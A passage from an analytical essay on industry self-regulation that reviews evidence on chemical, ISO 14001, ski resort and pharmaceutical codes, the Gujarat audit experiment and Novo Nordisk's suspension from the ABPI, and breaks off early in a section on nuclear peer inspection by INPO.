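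The published version of the emissions study does not support the claim that certification cuts pollution. Some writers have made that claim, including Li, Khanna and Vidovic, who relied on an early version of the study in 2014.

### Accidents after certification

The same group of researchers also tested whether certification affected accidents. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically significant effect, with or without a correction for which companies had joined.

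This result is much weaker than it sounds because serious accidents are rare. The 2014 version covered 1,460 plants over sixteen years and contained only 150 accidents, 55 of them at members' plants. Members had 3.2 accidents a year in the decade before certification and 3.8 a year afterwards, while non-members went from 5.9 to 6.0. A few more or fewer accidents would change the comparison.

In an appendix to their study, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) estimated that certification added 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year in the larger sample. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 fewer accidents to 0.64 more, and members' plants had only 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year. Certification could therefore have halved members' accidents or raised them by half without the study detecting it. The estimates for injuries and hospital admissions pointed towards an improvement, but they were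 barely larger than their standard errors.

Li and colleagues suggest that certification added nothing because companies already had good reason to prevent accidents. The data cannot distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that there were too few accidents to detect an effect.

They also repeated the earlier comparison between members and non-members on newer data. Over the full period, 1995–2010, they found no significant safety advantage from membership, which suggests that the benefit Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had found either faded or spread to the rest of the industry. In the appendix, members had fewer accidents in the certification years, a difference significant at the 10% level. But that estimate used the share of hazardous air pollutants in a company's emissions as its instrument, and in those years the share hardly predicted membership.

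Government inspectors may also have responded to the code. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, studied planned inspections by OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, which it schedules without an accident or complaint to prompt them. Members of Responsible Care received fewer of these inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. If a regulator eases off because a code is in place, the code's auditors partly replace government inspection, and total outside checking may hardly rise.

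### ISO 14001

The International Organization for Standardization publishes ISO 14001, and firms in any industry can apply for certification. A certified plant must have a system for setting environmental goals, meeting them and assessing progress. The standard does not limit how much the plant may pollute. The chemical association modelled its own certification on ISO 14001, so evidence about one scheme should help us judge the other.

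The early studies of ISO 14001 were favourable but unreliable. Several relied on questionnaires, probably filled in by the same managers who had decided to seek certification. Better studies compared the recorded emissions of certified and uncertified plants over time. Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) used different methods, and both found that certified American facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. They concluded that outside audits can make firms keep their commitments even when nobody publishes the results.

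Less encouragingly, King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) found that certification was a sign that a plant was working on its management system, but not that its emissions were falling. If anything, certified plants improved slightly less. Russo (2009) found lower emissions among early adopters, with further falls the longer a plant had been certified. Aravind and Christmann found that the gain depends on how fully a facility implements the standard. Their result would help explain the disagreement, since a sample with many plants that adopted the standard only symbolically would show a small average effect. It also means that auditors were certifying such plants, which an audit is supposed to prevent.

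ISO 14001 appears to cut emissions while Responsible Care certification did not, and one likely reason is that plants choose whether and when to seek ISO 14001. Toffel and Russo both argue that environmental leaders move first when a new certificate can set them apart from competitors, so some of the good record of certified plants may reflect the kind of plant that applies. The chemical association required all its members, good and bad performers, to be certified at roughly the same time, which makes Responsible Care a better test of what the audit itself does.

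The comparison is not entirely fair to Responsible Care, though. RC14001 existed because some members wanted or already held the international certificate. The 2005 rule changed little for those that already held it, so including them would make any effect on the other members look smaller.

### The conflict of interest when a firm pays its auditor

An auditor paid by the firm it audits has a reason to please that firm. If it reports a problem, the firm can hire a different auditor the next year, and a reputation for leniency will attract new clients. Auditors can also compete on price by doing less work, since a client that only wants a pass does not care how carefully they measure. The same arrangement exists in financial accounting, in the certification of food, flowers and timber, and in the carbon offset market, where firms buy credits for emission cuts made elsewhere.

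Evidence from finance suggests the problem is real. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether removing this dependence would make auditors more honest and factories cleaner. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state with about 5% of India's population and 19% of its registered manufacturing output. In 1996 the state's High Court had ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater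 and chimney gases, and send the readings to the regulator.

The court had tried to prevent abuse by barring audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, requiring audit teams to be recertified every two years, and letting the regulator disqualify firms that filed inaccurate reports. These rules did not work well. Auditors and factory owners said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and the factories in the study that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. The industry went to court to have the scheme scrapped because the regulator was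 not following up on the reports.

### How the Gujarat experiment worked

The experiment covered all 473 factories in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit. The researchers chose about half at random for a reformed audit in 2009 and 2010, while the others continued as before.

| | Ordinary audit | Reformed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
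| Who paid | The factory | A central fund raised for the study |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of the readings |

The colleges went back to the same places in the factory and measured the same pollutants, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Auditors knew a repeat visit was possible but not when one would happen. In the first year they faced no stated penalty for inaccuracy, although they may have expected to lose the work if their readings were consistently too low.

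In the second year accuracy affected their pay. For each pollutant, the researchers took the auditor's reading, subtracted the college's reading and divided by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, a measure of how widely those readings varied. Dividing in this way put pollutants measured in different units on one scale. They then averaged the results separately for water and for air and combined the two:

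score = (average gap for water + average gap for air) / 2

An auditor whose readings matched the colleges' exactly scored 0. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000, so the bonus did not raise the total cost.

To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of factories that had kept it. They did not warn the auditors or base their pay on the results. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves at 408 factories from both groups.

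### What happened to the reports and to the pollution

Under the old system, auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the colleges'. In 29% of cases, the auditor reported that a pollutant was within the legal limit when it was not. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than implausibly clean results.

Auditors working under the reformed system were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a reduction of 80%. Their readings were also higher, closing 50–70% of the gap with the colleges. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. The difference remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The same firms reported more honestly when the factory did not choose or pay them, so the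 improvement did not come from hiring better people.

In response, average emissions in the reformed group fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. This pattern fits the regulator's behaviour. Its records for 2008 to 2011 show 4,269 actions against factories in the sample, ranging from warning letters to orders cutting off their electricity. It kept the harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an accurate report.

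The result is strong evidence because factories were randomly assigned to the reformed audit, so selection bias is not a serious concern here, unlike in the studies of Responsible Care and ISO 14001. The experiment still had some problems. About 30% of the factories did not submit an audit in a given year, but the rate was similar in the two groups. Both groups also arranged audit visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls just for that day. That would lower the auditor's reading below the factory's normal level and, if anything, hide some of the improvement in the auditors' honesty.

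The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. Evidence outside the randomised comparison suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own in the second year. Higher fees alone do not seem to explain the reforms' effect. The new system paid 21,000 rupees more per audit than the old one, but taking the readings properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than not taking them, so a typical auditor earned no more from honest work than under the old arrangement.

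Duflo and colleagues argue that the fixed fee, the rechecking and the random assignment of auditors each depended on the others. An auditor who was paid a generous fixed fee but never checked could keep the money and also take a bribe from the factory. Rechecking would do little while factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements. The reasoning is convincing, although nobody has tested each part alone.

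### Which features of an outside check the evidence favours

The evidence best supports making auditors independent of the firm and having a second party recheck some of their work. Gujarat already required outside auditors to have formal qualifications, limited how long they could serve one client and had a rule for disqualifying those who cheated, yet nearly a third of their readings were false passes. Besides requiring an outside auditor, the rules therefore have to ensure that the auditor neither gains from a good report nor loses from a bad one.

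The evidence for a second feature, measuring results, is weaker but still useful. Auditors in Gujarat compared a factory's pollution with a numerical limit, whereas certifiers in Responsible Care and ISO 14001 checked whether a company had a system for managing it, so even an honest audit could pass a heavily polluting plant. This may explain why certification did so little for emissions, but the schemes differ in too many other ways to be sure. They applied to different industries in different countries, and American chemical plants already had to report their toxic releases to the government.

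Consequences matter as well. Factories in Gujarat cleaned up because a more accurate report would reach a regulator that could shut off their power, and the factories at greatest risk of this cut their pollution the most. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries, and a voluntary code is especially unlike the setting they studied. If the chemical association had assigned certifiers at random and paid them from members' dues, it would probably have received more truthful reports. But members would still have had little reason to fear a bad report, because the association was reluctant to expel anyone.

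## Ski resorts and other trade associations: who joins a code

Most early members of Responsible Care had joined their trade association before it had a code, so their high emissions are weak evidence about the kind of firm a code attracts. The American ski industry provides a better test because resorts could belong to the National Ski Areas Association (NSAA) without signing Sustainable Slopes, the environmental code it launched in 2000.

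The association created the charter with the EPA, the US Forest Service and other agencies. According to Little and Needham (2011), the charter encourages resorts to save water and energy, manage waste and vegetation, and protect wildlife habitat. High Country News reported in *Ski areas green image not backed by action* that the public policy scholars Jorge Rivera and Peter de Leon found the charter had no outside oversight, no specific performance standards and no penalties for poor performance. A resort could therefore hope for a greener reputation while doing no more than the law required.

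Many large western resorts operate in national forests, and around 2000 the Forest Service was tightening its rules for that land. One proposed plan for Colorado's White River National Forest, home to Vail, Aspen and Breckenridge, would have stopped ski areas from expanding. *Is greener whiter yet?* (Rivera 2011) examines Sustainable Slopes, a code the Forest Service endorsed, as one of the industry's ways of resisting such restrictions.

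### Which resorts signed

Rivera and De Leon (2004), in *Is Greener Whiter?*, studied ski areas in the western United States during the programme's first years. The only measure of performance they could find that did not come from the resorts themselves was the yearly report card published by the Ski Area Citizens' Coalition, an environmental group. In its data for 2001 and 2002, members were more likely than non-members to get poor grades. The Los Angeles Times, in *Ski resorts not so green*, put the sample at 175 resorts in the programme, but that is almost the whole national membership at the time, so it is probably not the number of western resorts compared.

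The two researchers wrote that members "appear to be displaying free-riding behavior", as quoted in Grist's *New Report Blasts Ski Industry's Voluntary Environmental Program*. They also criticised the Forest Service and the EPA for giving the programme unearned credibility.

Resorts replied that the grades were inappropriate data and missed much of what they did for the environment, according to *Academics, Areas Differ on Sustainable Slopes* (2004), a report in the ski industry trade journal SAM Magazine. The objection has some force, because the coalition, a campaign group, chose what to grade and marked resorts on expansion as well as pollution. A resort planning new runs would lose marks and would also have a good reason to sign a code that might placate the Forest Service. Members could then have scored worse than non-members even if they handled their waste and water equally well.

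The grades are better evidence of which resorts joined than of the code's effect. They come from the first two years, when membership could hardly have changed much at a resort, so the gap probably existed before anyone signed. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, although some poorly graded resorts may have signed because they meant to improve.

In 2006, Rivera, de Leon and Koerber revisited the question using grades from the programme's first five years. They found no evidence that members did better than non-members overall, or on expansion, pollution or wildlife, but members scored higher on conserving natural resources. Using less water and energy also cuts a resort's bills, so this result resembles the one for Responsible Care, whose members seem to have made more progress on safety, where improvements were profitable, than on emissions, where they mostly were not.

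By then the association was reconsidering the design. It wanted to "recognize higher levels of performance while encouraging broad participation", and its main proposal was to sort members into tiers, according to SAM Magazine's *Clearing the Air on Sustainable Slopes*. Those two aims conflict in a code with a single standard, as club theory predicts. *Why Do Firms Participate in Voluntary Environmental Programs?* (Tashman, Flankova and colleagues, 2021) pooled 127 studies of 23 programmes and described strictness as a trade-off for firms deciding whether to join. Tiers would keep entry easy and still let the better resorts distinguish themselves.

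Sustainable Slopes now has more than 200 members, up from 178 five years after it began. It offers them badges, artwork to display and the chance to apply for grants (NSAA, *Sustainable Slopes*). A resort that wants outsiders to believe its claims can also have them checked elsewhere. An independent auditor examined Aspen Skiing Company's environmental management in 2005, and the company kept its ISO 14001 certificate (Condon 2005, *Skico puts some punch behind eco-friendly claims*). If the best resorts come to rely on other certificates, the industry's own label will be less useful for identifying them.

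### Four associations compared

The ski resort example shows who may join a code that demands little, but not whether a stricter code would attract better firms. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash studied this in 2003 by comparing four trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. The more polluting firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. According to Lenox's summary, the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not.

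His summary does not name the four programmes, but they were very probably the codes that Nash compares in *Industry Codes of Practice*, using a chart taken from Lenox's earlier work. The table describes them as they stood in about 2000.

| Code | Condition of association membership? | Outside check | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical makers) | Yes | Optional | Other members learn who is lagging |
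| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | Yes | Compulsory | Expulsion |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forestry and paper companies) | Yes | Optional | Expulsion |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textile makers) | No; about a third of members joined | None | Peer pressure |

Responsible Care was presumably the programme that drew dirtier firms, since Lenox and King had already found that its members polluted more than their peers. If the programme that drew cleaner firms was one that could expel members, it was either the foresters' or the distributors'.

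The distributors' association required members to assess themselves, with the first report due in July 1992, and suspended several companies that missed the deadline. All of them later complied and rejoined. In 1994 it began requiring members to send their environmental policies to an outside company for checking, and the following year it expelled three firms that refused. In 1998 members voted for compulsory audits at their sites, and the association expelled nine more firms for refusing them.

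Every expulsion Nash describes was for refusing a check rather than for failing one. By April 2000 the auditors had visited more than 120 companies and found three whose management systems were too poor to pass. Those three got a year to fix the problems and had to pay for a second visit. The threat of expulsion therefore mainly screened out firms that would not let an inspector in. That may deter a company with something to hide, but it doesn't show that the companies that stayed became safer. Nash called for research on that question, because nobody had yet studied the distributors' results.

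The association also kept the names of the expelled firms secret, so their customers and neighbours could not respond. The chemical manufacturers that supplied the distributors had other ways to find out. Responsible Care obliged them to check how distributors handled their products, and their contracts allowed them to audit distributors' sites. A distributor with many suppliers faced many different audits, and distributors wanted a strict code so that one shared audit could replace them. A group of 18 manufacturers also paid for a more thorough inspection of distributors handling especially hazardous chemicals, to help decide which ones to do business with.

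That commercial pressure makes it hard to attribute the kind of firm that joined to the expulsions alone. A careless distributor might have stayed out because it feared expulsion or because it was already losing suppliers. Similarly, members of the textile code tended to supply clothing companies such as Levi's and The Gap, which had codes of their own, so those customers may have screened them before the association did.

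The sample of 4,000 firms helps to establish whether members of a particular code were dirtier than other firms in their industry. It also does little to explain why the codes differed, because there are only four codes to compare. Suppose that two programmes can expel members and two cannot, and that the two with the cleaner recruits are the two that can expel. Even if expulsion made no difference, that match would occur by chance one time in six. Lenox and Nash's actual result fit the pattern less neatly, and Lenox presents the role of expulsion as speculation.

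The causation could also run the other way. An association whose members are mostly clean can expel a laggard without losing much revenue or offending many others, whereas one full of laggards may not dare to. Nash describes associations as constantly preoccupied with keeping members, whose dues fund their budgets. Formal expulsions are also an imperfect measure of how strict an association is, because firms can be pushed into resigning. Some chemical companies reportedly resigned from Responsible Care under pressure to improve, although the association said it had never expelled anyone.

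The idea is still plausible, because Lenox suggests that poor performers can also drive away good ones. He describes "loners", firms that improve their own environmental record but stay out of the industry's code. Joining a club with a poor average record could damage a clean firm's reputation, and he notes that some Wall Street analysts thought Responsible Care's members were too conservatively managed. If clean firms stay away because dirty ones have joined, the members' average record gets worse and the next clean firm has even less reason to sign. Expelling laggards could interrupt that process, but it would do nothing about the firms that never join.

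### Pooling the results

In 2008 Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined nine studies, published between 1999 and 2007 and covering more than 30,000 firms, to see whether voluntary environmental programmes work. The United States had more than 200 such programmes at the national and regional levels. Darnall and Sides counted only measurable changes in pollution or in things that affect it, such as recycling and time spent in breach of the law. On average, firms outside the programmes performed 7.7% better than participants. Darnall blamed weak goals and members that took the credit without following the rules, according to *Study* (2008), a report of the findings in the trade magazine Environmental Protection. She suggested that some firms outside the programmes had set themselves harder targets.

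The 7.7% figure averages several kinds of performance, so it does not mean that participants emitted 7.7% more of anything. Pooling the studies does not remove any selection bias they share, and may only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading gap. The result is good evidence that participation was a poor guide to which firms were improving, but much weaker evidence that participation made firms worse.

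A single average also cannot show whether programmes with outside certification do better than those in which members grade themselves. A later review, *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024), combines 103 studies of 23 programmes to test whether the rigour of a programme's rules affects its members' environmental and financial results. It describes earlier research as inconclusive, partly because most studies looked at only one programme and so could not compare designs. Related research using the same method suggests that strict rules and governance are critical to preventing symbolic adoption. That agrees with Lenox and Nash and draws on far more evidence than their four programmes, although 23 is still a small number given that programmes differ in industry, country and sponsor as well as strictness.

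Even well-designed voluntary programmes may not achieve much. In *Motivating Without Mandates*, a 2016 review, Coglianese and Nash concluded that when studies find a statistically detectable effect, it is generally small. They argue that the most effective programmes depend on strong community pressure and a credible threat of regulation, so a voluntary programme can at best add modestly to government rules. This complicates the case for expulsion as a remedy, because losing membership hurts a firm only if somebody outside the association, such as a regulator or a large customer, treats non-members differently.

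## Medicine marketing codes in Britain and Sweden: small fines and suspension

The industry bodies that enforce drug companies' advertising codes in Britain and Sweden publish a report on nearly every case, naming the company and describing what it did, whereas the American chemical distributors' association kept secret the names of the firms it expelled.

The codes govern how companies promote medicines, mainly to doctors and pharmacists. They forbid misleading claims, promotion of a drug before regulators have approved it, advertising of prescription drugs to the public, and gifts that might influence what a doctor prescribes. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) wrote the first British code in 1958, and its Swedish counterpart followed in 1969. Much of what the codes forbid is also illegal, but government regulators in both countries leave a large part of everyday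 enforcement to the industry. Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, call this "delegated" self-regulation.

### From complaint to ruling

In Britain, enforcement usually starts with a complaint to the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), which the ABPI set up in 1993 to run the code. Anyone can complain, and the authority normally keeps individual complainants' names confidential. A company with a grievance against a competitor must first try to settle it directly. If its complaint fails, it pays the charge itself.

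A panel of the authority's staff rules on the evidence from both sides, and either side can appeal to a board chaired by a lawyer. Doctors, pharmacists, a nurse and lay members sit on that board alongside drug company executives. The independent members now outnumber the executives, according to PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025*.

A company that loses must promise in writing to stop the activity and to take all possible steps to avoid repeating it. It also pays a charge for each matter it loses. In 2014 the charge was about €3,600, or €13,200 after a failed appeal. The most serious breaches fall under Clause 2 of the code, which covers conduct that discredits the industry, and the authority advertises these in the medical press. The appeal board can also reprimand a company publicly, order an audit of its procedures or make it issue a correction. In the worst cases it reports the company to the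 ABPI's board, which can suspend or expel it from the association.

Sweden relies less on complaints. The industry association appoints a physician as examiner, and companies must send the examiner their printed and online advertisements, so the examiner can look for breaches without waiting for a complaint. A committee hears appeals and handles complaints from the government regulator. In 2014, charges ranged from about €4,500 for a simple offence to €15,800 for a serious one, with a maximum of €52,500 for companies that broke an earlier promise to stop.

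### What the rulings for 2004–2012 record

Zetterqvist and colleagues collected every complaint and ruling in Britain and Sweden over nine years, excluding those about veterinary drugs. The British authority received 933 complaints and found breaches in 597 cases. The Swedish bodies registered 916 and found breaches in 536, so each country averaged more than one breach a week. Most of the breaches involved misleading claims.

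The industry bodies classed 100 of the British cases and 101 of the Swedish ones as particularly serious. One was an advertisement by Takeda that denied any long-term cardiovascular concerns about its diabetes drug Actos and did not mention that the drug could worsen heart failure. In Sweden, Bayer kept claiming that its impotence drug Levitra worked rapidly, despite three successive rulings against the claim.

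Forty-six companies committed at least one serious breach, and seven committed more than ten each, led by Pfizer with 19. Those seven were all among the world's 17 largest drug companies. A company with more products and advertisements has more chances to break the rules, so the counts do not show that the largest companies were the most careless.

The two systems found breaches in very different ways.

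| Who raised the complaint | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Drug companies | 26% | 28% |
| Health professionals | 40% | 7% |
| Other individuals | 21% | 4% |
| Government medicines regulator | 0.8% | 11% |
| The industry body's own monitoring | 0.2% | 47% |

Competitors are well placed to spot a misleading claim about a rival drug, and they brought about a quarter of the complaints in both countries. The British authority was supposed to check advertisements routinely, but it opened only two cases that way in nine years, while the Swedish examiner opened 430. In Britain, doctors and other outsiders brought most of the complaints, and 45 came from current or former industry employees, compared with none in Sweden.

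As a result, each system probably missed breaches that the other caught. Some serious British cases concerned sales representatives' behaviour or hospitality. In one, a short Bayer meeting on erectile dysfunction led into a champagne reception and gourmet dinner. No serious Swedish case cited the rules on gifts and hospitality, and an examiner who reads advertisements is unlikely to see those rules broken. Even a diligent examiner may miss misleading advertisements. *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden* (Zetterqvist and Mulinari, 2013) had already described the Swedish system as a failure in the antidepressant market.

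The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many more breaches companies would have committed without the code. It counts the breaches that somebody reported and the industry confirmed, and does not measure how much promotion complied with the rules. The number of Swedish breaches fell by 23% over the period, but the number of advertisements and other items that companies submitted fell by 41%, so breaches per item rose by about 30%. That rise could reflect worse conduct, closer scrutiny or a change in the kinds of advertising that companies used.

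Zetterqvist and colleagues nevertheless concluded that self-regulation had not deterred companies enough. Their best evidence is repeat offences, since a company that breaks a promise it has just signed evidently did not fear the consequences much. They also point to the size of the charges, which from 2009 to 2012 averaged €447,000 a year in Sweden and €765,000 in Britain, or 0.014% and 0.0051% of drug sales. American companies, by comparison, spent an estimated 9% of their sales revenue on promotion in 2010.

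The American government recovered nearly $10.5 billion through whistleblower lawsuits between January 2009 and September 2012, which Zetterqvist and colleagues put at 0.8% of prescription drug sales. This is only loosely comparable with the British and Swedish charges, because the law behind those lawsuits covers every kind of false claim on the government. The British and Swedish charges also help to pay for running the system and were never meant to hurt companies financially. In Britain they did not cover the system's costs.

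### When a fine is worth paying

Suppose, as an invented example, that a misleading campaign would earn a company €10 million, that there is a one-in-five chance of somebody catching it, and that the fine is €50,000:

expected cost = chance of detection × cost if detected = 0.2 × €50,000 = €10,000

The company would expect to pay €10,000 to earn €10 million. If the fine were the only penalty, it would have to reach €50 million before the campaign stopped being worthwhile. Even €50,000 is high by British standards, since the totals for 2004 to 2012 imply an average of about €10,600 per case in which the authority found a breach.

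However, a company that obeyed the code would still advertise. If an accurate campaign would have earned €9.8 million, the misleading claim is worth only the extra €200,000. The fine is still too small to deter it, but publicity might not be. Suppose that doctors who read about the ruling trust the company less and that this costs it €1.5 million in sales. The expected cost becomes:

0.2 × (€50,000 + €1,500,000) = €310,000

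That is more than the claim was worth, so publicity on this scale could deter slight exaggeration, but not a false claim that accounts for most of a drug's sales.

Suspension adds little to the expected cost of an ordinary breach because it is rare. Three British rulings led to a suspension between 2004 and 2012, or at most one case in 200. If a suspension cost €5 million in audits, managers' time and lost influence, and the chance of detection were 20%, it would add only €5,000 to the expected cost (0.2 × 0.005 × €5 million). Suspension should be more likely for a flagrant breach. If it followed half of detections, it would add €500,000.

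The expected penalty for a breach is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, which nobody knows. Raising that chance from one in five to one in two would make the expected penalty two and a half times as large without changing the penalty itself. This is a strong argument for routine monitoring like Sweden's. Checking advertisements before they appear would go further, since a firm earns nothing from a misleading advertisement that never runs. The Swedish examiner already does this for vaccination campaigns and for drug information aimed at the public on company websites.

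### The suspension of Novo Nordisk

In February 2020 the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, which sold the weight-loss injection Saxenda, agreed to sponsor a British training company's weight-management course for up to 13,000 health professionals. It also paid for anyone who completed the course to receive a patient group direction for Saxenda, a written instruction that lets professionals such as pharmacists supply a medicine without a prescription for each patient. The document normally cost £79. Novo Nordisk's funding came to £13.70 a person, or about £178,000 for all 13,000.

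In June 2021 an anonymous health professional complained about a LinkedIn post that advertised the course without mentioning the sponsor. Novo Nordisk replied that it had supported the training at arm's length, that its lawyers had approved the arrangement, and that the complaint was malicious and defamatory. The case report, PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3525/6/21 COMPLAINANT v NOVO NORDISK* (2025), describes a course that covered Saxenda at length and other drugs hardly at all. One slide was titled "Pricing and Potential Profit". The sponsorship agreement let Novo Nordisk's staff attend the sessions and follow up with attendees.

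The panel found that the course was disguised promotion and that the free document was an inducement to prescribe. The appeal board agreed in September 2022. During the appeal Novo Nordisk accepted that the code would not have allowed the course if the company had created it itself. The appeal board publicly reprimanded the company, accusing it of "an obfuscation of responsibilities" (PMCPA, *Public reprimand for Novo Nordisk*, 2022), and reported it to the ABPI's board.

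Member companies sit on the ABPI's board. In October 2022 most of the board members present wanted to suspend Novo Nordisk immediately, but the rules required a majority of at least 75%, so the board ordered an audit instead. The audit suggested that the company was only then beginning to set up proper compliance procedures. In March 2023 the board voted unanimously to suspend the company for two years, with two further audits, regular progress reports and checks on its promotional material before use.

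Novo Nordisk's was the first suspension since that of Astellas in 2016, and the eighth time in 40 years that the board had imposed a sanction this serious, according to the ABPI. The company lost its place in all the association's groups, including the board, and its access to briefings. It still had to follow the code, and it could keep selling its medicines because only the government can withdraw a licence. Even so, the suspension was probably embarrassing because, as Research Professional News' *Novo Nordisk blocked from pharmaceutical industry group membership for two years* pointed out, a former president of the ABPI was a senior manager at the company.

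In April 2024, a year into Novo Nordisk's suspension, the board acknowledged some progress but doubted that the company's global management was taking the matter seriously. In March 2025, after the last audit, it voted unanimously to restore full membership without conditions. Novo Nordisk said it had considerably strengthened its compliance processes. The authority's auditors examined its procedures three times, which is better evidence than the company's own word, but they assessed its systems, and nobody has published a comparison of how often the company broke the code before and after.

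The audits did bring older breaches to light. Two academics complained that in the original case the authority had not considered whether Novo Nordisk had properly disclosed its payments, as the code requires. While under audit, the company reviewed its records and reported that it had failed to disclose almost £8 million paid to the health sector, blaming human error. It received another reprimand, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk reprimanded for failing to disclose payments of almost £8m*.

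Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk scolded by UK drug marketing watchdog* reports that the panel later decided the company's support for pharmacy chains' weight-loss services had also discredited the industry. Novo Nordisk breached Clause 2 again over a 2022 newspaper interview with its chief executive. The interview took place before the suspension, so that ruling is not evidence that the company broke the code again after being suspended.

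### Speed, expertise and embarrassment

The industry defends these codes on grounds other than fines, arguing that its bodies can stop a bad advertisement without going to court, that people who understand medicines judge the claims, and that companies care what their peers think. The British authority calls publicity its main sanction. When the ABPI readmitted Novo Nordisk, its chief executive said it was right that the company's "peers held them accountable", as quoted by ABPI (2025).

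Slow handling of complaints is currently the weakest part of this case, at least in Britain. Complaints received in 2021 took an average of 38 weeks to complete, and those received in 2023 took 60, according to PMCPA's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), a summary by the authority's chief executive. The average for 2024 was 52 weeks. Novo Nordisk's sponsorship was due to end in December 2021, six months before the company first promised to stop.

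The authority has since hired more panel members and begun to clear its backlog. It issued 161 rulings in 2025, up from 104 the year before. It also cut the number of cases waiting for a decision from 155 to 81, and then to 65 by the end of June 2026. The 2025 complaints it had completed by then took an average of 34 weeks, but that average will rise when the remaining 23 are finished.

The case for expertise is stronger. Deciding whether an advertisement misrepresents a clinical trial takes medical knowledge, and the British panel includes pharmacists, lawyers and people who have worked in drug companies. Of its rulings on complaints received in 2024, 98% were either accepted by both sides or upheld by the appeal board. That suggests the panel decides competently, although a company facing a small charge has little reason to spend money on an appeal.

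It is harder to assess whether embarrassment deters breaches. The industry replied to Zetterqvist and colleagues that publishing rulings drives good practice, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies often violate drug advertising codes, study finds* (2015). Breaches remain common, though executives may well dislike seeing their company's name in the medical press. The panel found at least one breach in 58% of the cases it decided from 2024 complaints, down from 65% the year before. Many recent cases involve social media, where an employee's post can count as advertising a prescription drug to the public, according to *UK PMCPA Publishes Revised Guidance For The Use Of Social Media* (Amos-Stone, 2026). Some of these breaches are probably careless, and training may prevent those better than a larger fine would.

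Companies also have a collective reason to make the system work, because the government could take it over. When the ABPI's board decided to suspend Novo Nordisk, it described self-regulation as a privilege that it had to protect. The MHRA, the British medicines regulator, still investigates some advertisements itself, so a company that did not care about its standing in the association would still have to deal with the regulator. The MHRA published further decisions in *Advertising investigations* (2026).

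## Nuclear power plants: peer inspection with insurers and a regulator behind it

A drug company that breaks the British marketing code can expect a published report and a small charge. American nuclear utilities, the electricity companies that run reactors, set up almost the opposite system when they began to police themselves. Their inspectors keep their reports secret, but a poor report can raise a company's insurance bill and, in a bad case, lead the government to step in.

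The system dates from the accident of March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a stuck valve let cooling water escape, operators misread their instruments and about half of the reactor core melted. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which blamed poor training and management as much as faulty equipment. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit company, before the end of the year. According to Zack Pate, its president at the time, INPO's early work was to evaluate plants, accredit their training, pass on news of mishaps and help plants in difficulty.

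The law does not require companies to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously. This is according to INPO's account of its own work in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a report by the federal safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO has 22 members, about 375 staff and an annual budget of about $110 million, most of it from members' dues.

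### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO visits each plant about every two years. A full review brings 18 to 25 experienced people, some of whom work at other companies' plants, and a smaller team comes midway between full reviews. INPO expected its members to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Others join its staff for 18 to 24 months, then return to their own companies with what they learned at competitors' plants.

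Before a visit, the team studies the plant's records and may watch work during a refuelling shutdown, when the site is busiest. On site, it puts the control room crew through simulated emergencies and observes areas including maintenance, radiation protection and fire protection. It also judges whether managers put safety ahead of other goals. The inspectors compare what they see with the industry's best practice, which often goes beyond the legal minimum.

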